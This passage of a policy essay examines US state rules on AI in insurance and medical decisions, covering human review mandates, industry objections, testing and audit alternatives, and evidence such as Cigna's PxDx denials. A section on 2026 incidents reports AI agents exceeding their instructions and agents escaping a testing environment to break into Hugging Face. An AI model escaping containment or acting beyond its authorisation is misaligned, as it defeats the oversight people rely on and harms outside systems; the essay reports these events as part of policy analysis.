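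The one advantage of a human reviewer is that Kolb's doctor can ask what evidence would change the decision, and the reviewer can change it during the call. Otherwise, the argument supports a right to specific reasons more directly than it supports a human decision. Legislators mostly seem to want something similar. Nibbelin reports that Will Melofchik, who heads the National Council of Insurance Legislators, said most of them do not want proprietary code but do want insurers to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or when AI is behind a nonrenewal.

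### Why medicine and insurance

Supporters of human review single out health care and insurance, rather than software that recommends films or sorts email, because the harm there can be serious, hard to reverse and difficult for the injured person to notice.

In one AMA survey, 23 percent of physicians said prior authorization had led to a patient's hospitalization, 18 percent said it had contributed to a life-threatening event, and 8 percent linked it to a disability, according to the North Carolina Medical Society's *AMA survey physicians say prior authorization stands in the way*. These are physicians' own judgments about prior authorization in general, so they do not show how much harm AI caused. The reported harms do show why correcting a denial later may not be enough, since a patient's tumor can grow for months before a successful appeal pays for treatment.

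Delay can also harm patients even when the final decision is correct. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients have called Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot "horrendous" and full of red tape. Federal officials say prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs. Adding human review could make the delays worse unless the plan hired enough reviewers.

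People may also not notice the harm. A patient who receives a denial may assume that a doctor read her file, and a patient whose diagnostic software missed a tumor may have no reason to seek a second opinion. Levy (2026) writes in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that state legislators increasingly target parts of life where people deal with AI without knowing it.

Insurance pricing fits these criteria less well than medical denials do. A driver may never discover that she overpaid, but an insurer can usually refund the money. An unaffordable home insurance premium is more serious, because a homeowner who loses her coverage just before a fire cannot later buy insurance for the damage. Pricing's weaker fit with the criteria helps explain why states more often require a human to decide medical denials than prices.

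### Public opinion and regulators' motives

Politicians also have electoral reasons to act. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters were very or extremely concerned about AI, including majorities of both parties. A KFF poll the next month found widespread discontent with prior authorization and similar practices, according to KFF Health News. A bill against AI denials lets a legislator respond to both concerns. Neither result measures how many voters would accept slower decisions or higher premiums in exchange for human review.

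Melofchik said that constituents' complaints also help set legislators' priorities and that headlines about "denial by AI" keep up the pressure, to which doctors add. In a recent AMA survey, 74 percent of doctors said denial rates had risen over several years and 60 percent were concerned that AI might be making this worse, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs remain skeptical of insurers' pledge to ease prior auth*.

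Insurance commissioners also want to keep insurance regulation in the states, and they fear that Congress will take over if they do too little. At an NAIC meeting in March 2025, the law professor Peter Kochenburger complained that consumers had not gained "a single, specific right" since the organization adopted its AI principles in 2020. Pennsylvania's commissioner, Michael Humphreys, agreed that regulators had to move faster. He said that if they wanted to keep arguing against federal minimums and maximums, "we had better start doing something" (Hilton, 2025, *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*).

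Godfread has warned that broad federal AI rules could undermine insurers' analytics and the protections that keep insurers solvent. His concern and Humphreys's are reasons for states to regulate AI, but not for them to choose human review over testing or disclosure.

Other officials describe their aims more generally. Oregon's governor wants state regulators to identify harmful uses of AI, according to McNamara. California's insurance department says it wants to protect consumers while supporting "responsible innovation", according to the Oakdale Leader.

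### The 2026 AI agent incidents

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had exceeded their instructions or broken into outside systems. State attorneys general have used these incidents to argue for regulation. In September, 26 of them, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, asked Congress to regulate the most advanced AI systems. Their letter centered on OpenAI agents that escaped a testing environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*).

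The attorneys general asked for federal oversight of safety testing, public investigations of incidents and the preservation of state AI laws. They warned of threats to the financial system, infrastructure and national security, but their reported requests did not include human review of insurance or medical decisions.

Insurance regulators do not appear to have cited the incidents as a reason for their own rules. The closest candidate for a response to the incidents is Connecticut's December proposal that insurers be able to halt unauthorized AI actions, which Rodriguez reported less than three months after the state's attorney general signed the letter. The timing suggests a connection but does not establish one. Connecticut's rules for state employee health plans came out a week before the letter. Golvala, a journalist, described a national debate about the dangers of AI at the time, but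 the comptroller did not give that debate as a reason for the rules.

New York's financial regulator is asking how companies use AI agents that deal with consumers, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026).

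## The case against slowing adoption

Insurers' trade associations lead the opposition to mandatory human review. The Trump administration, technology companies and some hospital leaders also want fewer state limits on AI. For example, insurance groups opposed Florida's House Bill 527, which would have required a person to make every claim denial, while groups representing hospitals and doctors supported it, according to WUSF (2025). The bill passed the Florida House on March 5, 2026 and died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2025).

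Most opponents of such bills say that the necessary rules already exist, and few say that insurers should be free to use AI however they like.

### Existing law

In July 2025, ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, and NAMIC (2025), the trade associations for life, health, property and casualty, and mutual insurers, told the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) that a model law on AI would be "premature". They argued that insurance law is "technology-neutral" because it prohibits certain results, such as an unfair denial, and holds the insurer responsible whatever tool it used. On this view, a separate rule for AI would add paperwork but no protection. Paul Martin of NAMIC told Florida legislators that AI is not "an end run for insurance companies around a state's statutes", according to Carrier Management (2025).

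The Insurance Council of Texas points to two chapters of the state's insurance code, on unfair trade practices and unfair claims handling, that already let the regulator examine an insurer's AI. Scott Harrison of the American InsurTech Council, which represents insurance technology companies, told regulators that the US Justice Department had applied ordinary antitrust law to settle a real estate case over AI tools in a price-fixing scheme (NAIC, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*, 2025).

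Regulators agree that existing law covers AI, as NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026) confirms, but they disagree about whether more is needed. New Hampshire's insurance department recommended a "wait-and-see" approach to a model law, and an official from Virginia's department called a model law premature. Colorado's department wanted to keep working on one.

But a law against wrongful denials does not require a person to look at a claim before the insurer denies it. Representative Hillary Cassel, the Republican who sponsored the Florida bill, asked three industry witnesses which state law prevented an insurer from denying a claim solely because of AI. None of them named one (Hurtibise, *Insurance laws will protect us from AI decision making, experts tell panel*, 2025). Nonpartisan legislative staff later wrote that Florida's insurance code does not regulate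 insurers' use of AI (Florida House of Representatives, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, 2026).

Laws that regulate results also depend on somebody noticing a bad result. J.P. Wieske, also of the American InsurTech Council, estimated that a state insurance department handles about 11,000 complaints a year, while health insurers process three billion claims, according to NCOIL's *Financial Services & Multi-Lines Issues Committee Draft Minutes* (2025). Even if every complaint concerned a health claim, fifty departments would receive complaints about roughly one claim in 5,500.

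At the same meeting, Representative Matt Lehman of Indiana described an insurance agent whose home insurance quote stopped halfway. The underwriter said only that the home did not qualify because of "AI and other factors". Lehman asked how it could be premature to regulate something that insurers were already using. NAMIC's Matt Overturf replied that a person following the same guidelines would have reached the same decision, only later. He may have been right, but the agent did not know which guideline the home had failed, so could not correct a mistake.

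The argument is stronger when doctors use AI as a tool than when an AI renews prescriptions by itself, because doctors are already accountable for their decisions, while the liability of the AI's developer is unsettled.

### Human error

Opponents of mandatory review say critics of AI compare it with an ideal reviewer, when the person it would replace may be rushed or working from old guidelines. Overturf told NCOIL that proposed rules often wrongly assume AI is riskier for consumers than human decision-making. Wieske cited Georgia's $20 million in fines against insurers for noncompliance in one area as evidence that human involvement does not prevent mistakes. Michigan senator Lana Theis, who processed health insurance claims in the 1990s, could not think of any part of the job that AI would not do faster and more accurately.

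The InsurTech Coalition's *Opposition to the Proposed “Model Act Regarding Insurers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence”* (2025) questions whether a human reviewer could list all the information behind a denial. Software could keep such a record automatically.

Researchers outside the industry share some of this skepticism about current practice. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that many denials by human reviewers and older software are wrong. If a plan's physicians wrongly deny 8 of every 100 requests and a new program would wrongly deny 5, banning the program because it makes mistakes would lead to three more wrongful denials per 100 requests.

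But a regulator needs both error rates to make that comparison. Mello and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well these tools work, and many insurers do not document their models' accuracy. The regulator should also compare the program alone with a physician who uses it, since the two together might make fewer mistakes than either alone.

A model that learns from reviewers' decisions can also repeat their mistakes. Wieske, who opposes a simple human review rule, acknowledged that AI "can run amok really fast".

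### The cost of review

Wieske told NCOIL that software now settles more than 90 percent of claims at many health insurers without human involvement. Many of the resulting denials require no judgment, such as when a doctor's office submits the same bill twice or a patient has reached the policy's payment limit. The InsurTech Coalition also cites claims that fall below the deductible and claims filed after a policy expired.

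A broadly worded law could require a person to review even simple calculations. A Florida bill covered any "algorithm", which it defined as little more than a rule-based calculation. Under the bill, an insurer's software could have recommended denying a $400 claim on a policy with a $500 deductible, but a qualified person would have had to analyze the claim independently before the insurer denied it.

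Opponents have mostly said this would be expensive without estimating the cost. Wieske gave no figure, and neither did Associated Industries of Florida, a business group that warned the bill could slow claims and raise costs (AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026)). The Florida House of Representatives staff called the cost to insurers "indeterminate".

Having a person review every denied health insurance claim would cost roughly $1.25 billion a year, or about 42 cents for every claim processed, assuming that insurers deny one in ten of their three billion claims a year and that a reviewer who costs $50 an hour spends five minutes on each denial. If each review took half an hour, the cost would be $2.50 per claim processed. Insurers already pay people to review some of these denials, so the added cost would be lower.

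Delays in approving care could matter more to patients than cost. In an AMA survey, more than eight in ten physicians said that problems with prior authorization led patients to abandon treatment, according to Axios' *Health plans pledge to simplify pre-treatment reviews* (2025). Plans approve most requests, and Mello and colleagues think software could approve the clear ones quickly and leave physicians more time for the rest. Requiring a physician to sign every approval would remove that benefit, but most state laws do not restrict automated approvals.

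Florida legislators amended their bill to clarify that a person had to review only denials and reduced payments. Medicare Advantage plans eventually approve 98 percent of requests for medical services and 90 percent of requests for drugs, according to AHIP's *Prior Authorization* (2025). Those figures count denials reversed on appeal as approvals, so reviewers would see somewhat more than the remaining 2 and 10 percent. Even so, by the industry's figures, a rule limited to prior authorization denials would not affect most requests.

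### What insurers have conceded

In June 2025, AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association announced voluntary commitments on prior authorization. UnitedHealthcare, Aetna, Cigna, Elevance and Kaiser Permanente were among those that joined, according to Axios. In a letter to NCOIL, AHIP's chief executive, Tuffin (2025), wrote that medical professionals would continue to review every request that a plan did not approve for clinical reasons, "a standard already in place". The companies also promised to issue at least 80 percent of electronic approvals in real time in 2027, if the doctor had supplied all the necessary records.

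Two months later, Pennsylvania's commissioner, Michael Humphreys, asked health insurers' representatives whether their members supported having a human involved before any adverse prior authorization decision. Randi Chapman of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association said yes and acknowledged a risk to patients if plans relied too much on AI, according to the NAIC. At NCOIL's November meeting, AHIP's Miranda Motter said health insurers do not use AI to deny prior authorization when clinical issues are involved.

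These statements weaken the cost argument against laws on clinical denials. If a medical professional already reviews each of these denials, a law requiring that review should add little beyond the cost of proving compliance. If the law would be expensive, some insurers are probably not doing what the industry says they do. Insurers can still reasonably object to reviewing duplicate bills by hand, but legislators can address that by limiting the law to denials based on medical necessity.

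The pledge also sets no minimum review time and covers only clinical denials. When Maine's superintendent, Robert Carey, asked whether people also reviewed other denials, such as those for services a policy excludes, Chapman's recorded answer did not settle the question. The AMA greeted the pledge with "cautious optimism" and supports a bill in Congress that would write prior authorization reforms into law (AMA's *Action must follow pledges on prior authorization reform*).

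Insurance technology companies have also changed their position. In August 2025, the American InsurTech Council told regulators that a model AI law was premature. By November, it had drafted one that would require insurers to supervise and test their AI but not to have a person review each denial. Wieske said the council expected states to propose "bad AI laws" and preferred an interim step.

### Different rules in every state

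A company that operates nationally may have to follow dozens of different AI laws. Much of the cost of understanding a law is the same for a company of any size, so it takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose compliance costs $40,000 a year per state. A start-up with $10 million in annual revenue would pay $800,000 a year to comply in twenty states, or 8 percent of its revenue. For an insurer with $100 billion in revenue, the same amount would be less than 0.001 percent.

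Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News that dealing with a patchwork of state and federal laws takes time away from getting patients care. AI leaders at two large health systems warned the White House that differing state rules "will further slow adoption of health AI" (UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). The EHR Association, whose members make electronic health record software, wants a single federal approach based on risk, according to MedTech Dive. OpenAI has made a similar complaint about a different kind of state rule, safety reviews of the most advanced AI models.

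President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws adds the premise that the United States is in a race with its adversaries and that its AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". That premise may be relevant to rules for companies that build advanced models, but it is less clear how a Nebraska rule on who may deny an MRI would affect the race.

The argument against a patchwork of state rules supports uniform rules, whether strict or lenient. Blood Cancer United, a patient group, used it to support the NCOIL model law, saying that a model would create a regulatory floor across the states. The insurers' associations want more states to adopt the NAIC bulletin, which would also make the rules more uniform, but they oppose turning it into a model law. A small health plan that operates in one state does not have to follow fifty sets of rules.

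Insurers may also face more overlapping rules if state insurance regulators do nothing. Colorado's insurance commissioner, Michael Conway, argues that "somebody else will fill that void" (S&P Global, 2026). APCIA asked Maryland legislators to remove insurers from a general AI bill (APCIA's *House Bill 1331*, 2025).

### Risk-based pricing

In pricing, the industry mainly opposes tests for disparate impact and limits on data. Klarkowski (2025) sets out NAMIC's argument in *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and Risk-Based Pricing*. Better data let an insurer sort customers more accurately by risk. Competition then lowers prices for low-risk customers, and insurers become more willing to cover high-risk customers because they can charge them enough to pay the expected claims.

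Suppose half of an insurer's drivers each cost $600 a year in claims and the other half each cost $1,400. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges everyone the average of $1,000. (The example ignores expenses and profit.) A competitor with a better model identifies the safer drivers and offers them $700. They leave, and the first insurer now collects $1,000 from each driver who costs $1,400. It has to raise its prices or lose money until it fails.

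Klarkowski also argues that charging everyone similar prices can hurt poorer people. A middle-class driver of a Toyota in the suburban Midwest could subsidize a billionaire who uses a self-driving feature on Los Angeles highways.

In this example, though, the riskier half of drivers pays $400 more under accurate prices, while total claims and the average cost of insuring a driver stay the same unless the new prices persuade people to drive more safely. The threat to solvency also depends on competitors having better information. If a state bars all insurers from using certain data, no competitor can use it to take the safer drivers, although some of those drivers may buy less coverage. Colorado's and New York's rules also do not require equal prices for everyone, so part of Klarkowski's argument is against a policy those states have not adopted.

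Klarkowski does not measure how much AI has lowered premiums or widened coverage. When a Florida legislator asked why premiums had not fallen, APCIA's Gary Sullivan replied that competition had brought homeowners' rates down. But Hurtibise reports that only 19 of 90 companies reduced their average cost to policyholders between January and May 2025, and that industry leaders credited changes in state law with stabilizing rates.

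More precise pricing could eventually undermine the risk sharing that insurance depends on. Klarkowski considers this unlikely because one person's claims history is too short to predict future losses reliably. North Dakota's commissioner, Jon Godfread, is less sure. According to Nibbelin, he said exact individual risk scores might conflict with traditional insurance pools and that the solution was still "TBD".

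### The argument from delay

If an AI tool would prevent more harm than it causes, every month that a law keeps it off the market leaves some people worse off, but nobody can identify them. A patient injured by an AI can sue and appear in the news, while a patient who would have avoided a stroke with faster care does not know that a law contributed to it. Legislators may therefore pay too much attention to harm from AI and too little to harm from delay. Economists have long made the same argument about slow drug approvals.

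The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan describes health care as "especially slow to adopt" AI, partly because of complicated regulation, and calls for a "try-first" attitude, according to Fierce Healthcare's *White House releases AI Action Plan, looks to speed adoption in healthcare*. Sullivan told Florida legislators that as more Americans retire, the standard of living "will plummet without tools like AI", according to Carrier Management.

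Suppose 10,000 patients a month have trouble renewing a prescription, and 10 of them end up in the hospital because they run out of medicine. An AI that renews prescriptions would prevent 5 of those hospitalizations but cause 2 others through its mistakes. Delaying it for a year would lead to 36 additional hospitalizations. If the AI caused 10 hospitalizations a month instead of 2, the same delay would prevent 60. The case against delay therefore depends on evidence that the tool is safe, which a state may not have when it decides whether to allow it.

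The case against slowing adoption also depends on whether a law keeps the tool from people who have no good alternative. Bans on AI therapy probably come closest to doing that. Someone in Nevada who cannot find or afford a therapist might be better off with a good chatbot than with nothing, though a bad one could make her worse. The argument is much weaker against a rule that only stops health plans from denying care without a clinician, because the plans can still use AI to approve care.

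Supporters of human review point out that patients may not notice harm from AI either. A limited pilot such as Utah's can reduce the harm from both AI and delay, but only if enough people use it to produce useful evidence.

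## The case for testing and monitoring AI instead of reviewing each decision

Supporters of a third position want the law to judge how well the whole system works, including the software and anyone who checks it, instead of requiring a person's signature on each decision. For example, one health plan might employ a physician who signs 100 AI-drafted denials a day and almost never disagrees with the software. Another might have no such physician but be required to prove, before launch and every few months afterward, that its software wrongly denies fewer than 1 request in 100. Supporters think the second plan's patients may be safer.

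Legal scholars and researchers have developed most of this argument. The American InsurTech Council's draft model law is an industry version of it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes people in the loop, on the loop, and "over the loop". Those over the loop set a system's goals and review its overall results. Supporters of testing would move much of the human work from approving decisions to monitoring the system and reviewing its results.

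### Green's argument

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, as Nebraska does for health coverage. Fourteen emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green wrote about courts, police and welfare agencies, but many of the documents also cover private companies, and he thinks much of his analysis applies to companies too.

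Green argues that an agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. He concludes from the research that people often accept bad recommendations and override good ones, and that training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

If that is true, a review requirement can make a poor tool look safe. Green's main example is a 2016 Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis*, in which the state's supreme court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. He finds this circular because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if it does change some, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so. A rule that bars insurers from denying coverage solely on the basis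 of an AI tool's output also fails to address whether the tool is good enough to influence denials. *Humanwashing* (2026), which builds on Green, describes how exempting systems that involve a person gives companies a reason to claim that someone is involved without explaining what that person does.

Requiring human review also moves blame toward the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose such a tool were more responsible than the officers who used it.

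Green complained that no policy he surveyed defined meaningful human review. Colorado now has a definition, but it does not address his other complaint, that the usual conditions for such a review, including the authority to overturn the result, are either hard to achieve or unlikely to improve decisions. Better experiments could prove him wrong about that. He also suggests some ways to improve review, such as having the reviewer record a preliminary decision before seeing the software's answer.

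### Proof before use

Green would replace the general requirement for human review with "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and show that any planned human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software was. For the rest, the software's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. The table shows his four combinations, with examples from insurance and medicine in place of his own.

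| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy software** | Mostly or only software (rejecting a duplicate bill) | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows that it helps (denying Kolb's MRI) |
| **Untrustworthy software** | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows that it helps (reading blurry roof photographs) | Only people (treating a suicidal patient) |

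Green's grid therefore offers little support to an insurer that wants to automate medical denials, because it leaves those decisions mostly to people even when the software is good. It offers more support for automated pricing, where the law leaves little room for discretion in individual cases.

He also wants tests of the person and the software together. Researchers would first run a quick, cheap laboratory experiment in which laypeople use the tool, then repeat it with practitioners. Kolb's plan could test physicians alone, the software alone and physicians using the software on 500 old requests with known correct answers. If the physicians using the software did no better than the software alone, the plan could not present their signatures as a safeguard.

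A public approval requirement is harder to apply to private companies. Green's example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the city council's consent to use surveillance technology. Insurers don't answer to a council, so the nearest equivalent might be a hearing before the insurance commissioner, and the insurer would probably ask to keep its model's details secret.

### What the person is for

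Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) are more cautious in *Humans in the Loop*, taking no position on whether people or algorithms should decide, partly because they disagree with one another. They criticize what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they see something that software does badly, add a person who does it well, and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. It can instead have the weaknesses of both, as in a slow process where a hurried person defers to inflexible software.

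Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to say what the human reviewer is supposed to do. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, respecting the patient's dignity, taking responsibility, slowing the system down and keeping a job. They suspect that protecting jobs helps explain why the AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence". The role determines what the reviewer needs. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a denial needs to understand it but may not need the power to reverse it, and someone who is there only to absorb blame, a "liability sponge", needs no power at all.

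Formal power to overrule the software may not be enough either. Many states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing opioids and other controlled drugs. The company behind one such algorithm insists that doctors make the decision, but a doctor who ignores a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. A health plan physician whose employer tracks how often she departs from the software could face similar, if milder, pressure.

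Once lawmakers have named the role they want a human reviewer to play, they may find a better way to fill it. Performance measures and audits can correct errors, disclosure rules can supply reasons, and a right to contest the decision can protect dignity. If lawmakers still want a person, Crootof and colleagues suggest copying railroad regulation, which makes companies log hazards and write down their assumptions about how operators will behave, so that someone can check those assumptions later.

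Recent work mostly tries to fix human oversight rather than abolish it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for review without enough time, evidence or authority, and recommends testing whether reviewers have real power. A regulator could do this by planting known mistakes in a reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who genuinely monitors a system may oversee it better than someone who approves each case with little scrutiny.

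### The available tools

A state that followed this approach could combine several requirements, starting with a test before launch. The health plan could run its software on past requests and compare the results with new decisions made by independent physicians. It should not compare them with its own past decisions, because some of those may have been wrong.

The state would also set a threshold in advance, such as a wrongful denial rate of no more than 1 percent overall and 2 percent for any large group of patients. Without one, a company that finds a 4 percent error rate can decide afterward that it is acceptable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes comparison with preset limits in its account of monitoring.

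After launch, auditors would check a random sample of decisions. The sample would include denials that nobody appealed, so it could provide the error rate missing from the dispute over nH Predict. The NAIC's evaluation tool, by contrast, collects information about an insurer's models and controls.

Companies would also report serious incidents, and someone would need the power to stop the system, much as Connecticut's December proposal would require. A threshold is of little use if the software keeps running for six months after crossing it. Doctronic sends Utah monthly reports, and the state can require changes if it sees a risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

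Liability would give companies a reason to test and monitor their AI well. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the person who reviews the output to the people who build the product, and notes that contracts often shield developers from liability for harm their products cause. If a vendor had to pay for wrongful denials, it would have more reason to fix the software than to write a warning telling physicians to use their judgment.

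### How many clean cases are enough

An auditor who finds no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases can say with 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, but not that it is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* cases are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting that chance at 5 percent gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. For 99 percent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*.

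Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects they have not yet seen. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the researchers could rule out only rates above 2.4 per 1,000.

The table applies the rule to the points at which Utah's two prescribing pilots loosen oversight, assuming that reviewers find no errors at all.

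| Clean cases | Highest error rate still plausible | Errors in the next 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance) | 3% | 300 |
| 500 (Nolla's physicians start checking only a sample) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 1,250 in one group of medicines (Doctronic's physicians start checking only a sample) | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

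These are upper limits, so the true rates could be much lower. A 0.6 percent rate might also be tolerable if the typical error is a cream that does nothing, but it would be alarming if the error could kill someone.

Rare but grave errors are the hardest to rule out. If software made a fatal mistake once in 10,000 cases, there would be a 95 percent chance that 500 cases contained none. Ruling out that error rate would take about 30,000 cases without a fatal mistake. Doctronic completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, and at that pace 30,000 would take more than 37 years.

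Regulators can partly solve this problem by testing the AI on made-up cases designed to expose dangerous errors. If 1 patient in 500 takes a dangerous combination of drugs, a random sample of 500 will include about one such patient, but a tester can write 500 such cases in an afternoon. This only works for dangers that somebody has thought of.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If Nolla's physicians caught only half of the AI's errors, 500 cases with no detected errors would rule out only error rates above 1.2 percent. The rule applies to subgroups too, so if 50 of the 500 patients had dark skin, the limit for them would be 6 percent.

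In real pilots, physicians sometimes disagree with the AI. In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, they agreed with 91 percent of its recommendations to renew prescriptions, according to Fierce Healthcare. The rule of three applies only when no errors were observed, so it can still be used for serious errors if there were none, but not for errors in general. A single serious error in 500 cases would raise the upper limit on the serious error rate from 0.6 to about 0.95 percent.

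### Objections

An audit may come too late for the person whose case went wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concedes that reviewing overall results "sees individual harm late". According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, physicians check about 10 percent of Doctronic's prescription renewals at random after the early stages. At that rate, a dangerous renewal would have about a 90 percent chance of going unchecked. Even if a physician did check it, the patient might already have taken the drug.

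Supporters can answer that a careless reviewer would not have saved her either, but a careful one might have. It would be better to match oversight to the stakes by auditing approvals and having a person review decisions that could do serious harm. Mello and colleagues roughly agree. They call much existing review "toothless" and want insurers to vet and monitor their tools, but they also want a medical professional to assess complex requests without an AI summary that recommends denial.

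Regulators may also lack the staff and data to supervise all this testing. Mello and colleagues report that one large insurer has 1,000 AI tools. An examiner who spent a week on each would need about 19 years, so a state would have to focus on the few that can hurt people most. Some vendors' contracts also limit what regulators can see. Cole and colleagues report that about 16 percent of home insurers and 12 percent of health insurers told state regulators they used outside data or models under such contracts. States could refuse to allow models with these restrictions, but they would need the expertise to understand the information they then received.

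If the state cannot test an AI system, the company will test its own, and a favorable result can mean as little as a physician's signature given without real review. Crootof and colleagues raised this concern about the European Union's draft AI law, which would have let many developers assess their own products. The same concern applies to Doctronic's early results until Utah finishes its independent review.

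Finally, software that passes a test may perform differently a year later, because vendors update models and even an unchanged model can drift. Cole and colleagues suggest that regulators recommend how often insurers should test, for example quarterly or annually. A yearly test could leave a faulty update in place for months. Weekly audits would find it sooner, but small ones can miss it at first. If an update pushed the error rate to 5 percent, an auditor who checked 20 cases a week would have a 36 percent chance of finding no errors in the first week and about a 5 percent chance of finding none in the first three weeks.

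A major update also weakens the evidence from earlier clean cases, because they came from a different model. Doctronic's AI averaged fewer than 67 renewals a month through September. If the company had substantially changed its model every month, a typical version would have handled fewer than 100 cases before being replaced.

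## Do human reviewers catch the AI's errors?

Requiring a person to approve each denial protects patients only if that person notices when the software is wrong. The evidence comes from an insurer whose doctors signed denials in bulk and from experiments in which researchers gave doctors AI advice and counted the mistakes.

### Cigna's PxDx system

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial.

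Cigna's PxDx software is closer to a lookup table than to modern AI. It lists the diagnoses that justify each test or procedure and flags any claim whose diagnosis is not on the list. A company doctor then signs the denial. A former Cigna doctor said signing took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about ten years of full-time work at ten minutes each.

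One of her denials was for a $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed that the patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor presumably spent more than 1.2 seconds on the case and still made the wrong decision, so extra time does not guarantee a good review.

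Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, which is why Cigna used to pay many small claims without checking them. In 2014, the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the PxDx list would let it deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Fully reviewing each of those claims would probably have cost more than it saved.

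Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. It also said the reviews happen after patients receive care, so they do not deny anyone treatment. In its formal answer to a lawsuit by patients in California, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Its fullest defense is in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarize their case. There, Cigna wrote that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another.

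In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the lawsuit against Cigna continue. Cigna had argued that it complied with its health plans' terms because doctors used the system. Drozd wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with a plan's plain language, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money.

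Two of the original patients remained in the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the schedule both sides proposed, the patients would ask for class action status by October 29, 2026, and written arguments on that request would continue until March 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. Drozd was judging only whether the patients had a plausible claim, so no court has yet decided how long Cigna's doctors spent on each case or how many of the denials were wrong.

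### People and AI together

Cigna's doctors may have barely reviewed the claims, but experiments can show what happens when people do pay attention. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so its results mostly describe older AI. People who used AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

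The results depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. When the same researchers used bird photographs instead, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to ignore it. Showing people the AI's explanation or its level of confidence made no significant difference.

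If that pattern holds, a physician's review will become less useful as a health plan's software improves. However, most of these experiments measured overall performance, while most state laws require review only of denials. A physician who can only overturn denials cannot add wrongful ones, though she may approve some care that the plan should have refused.

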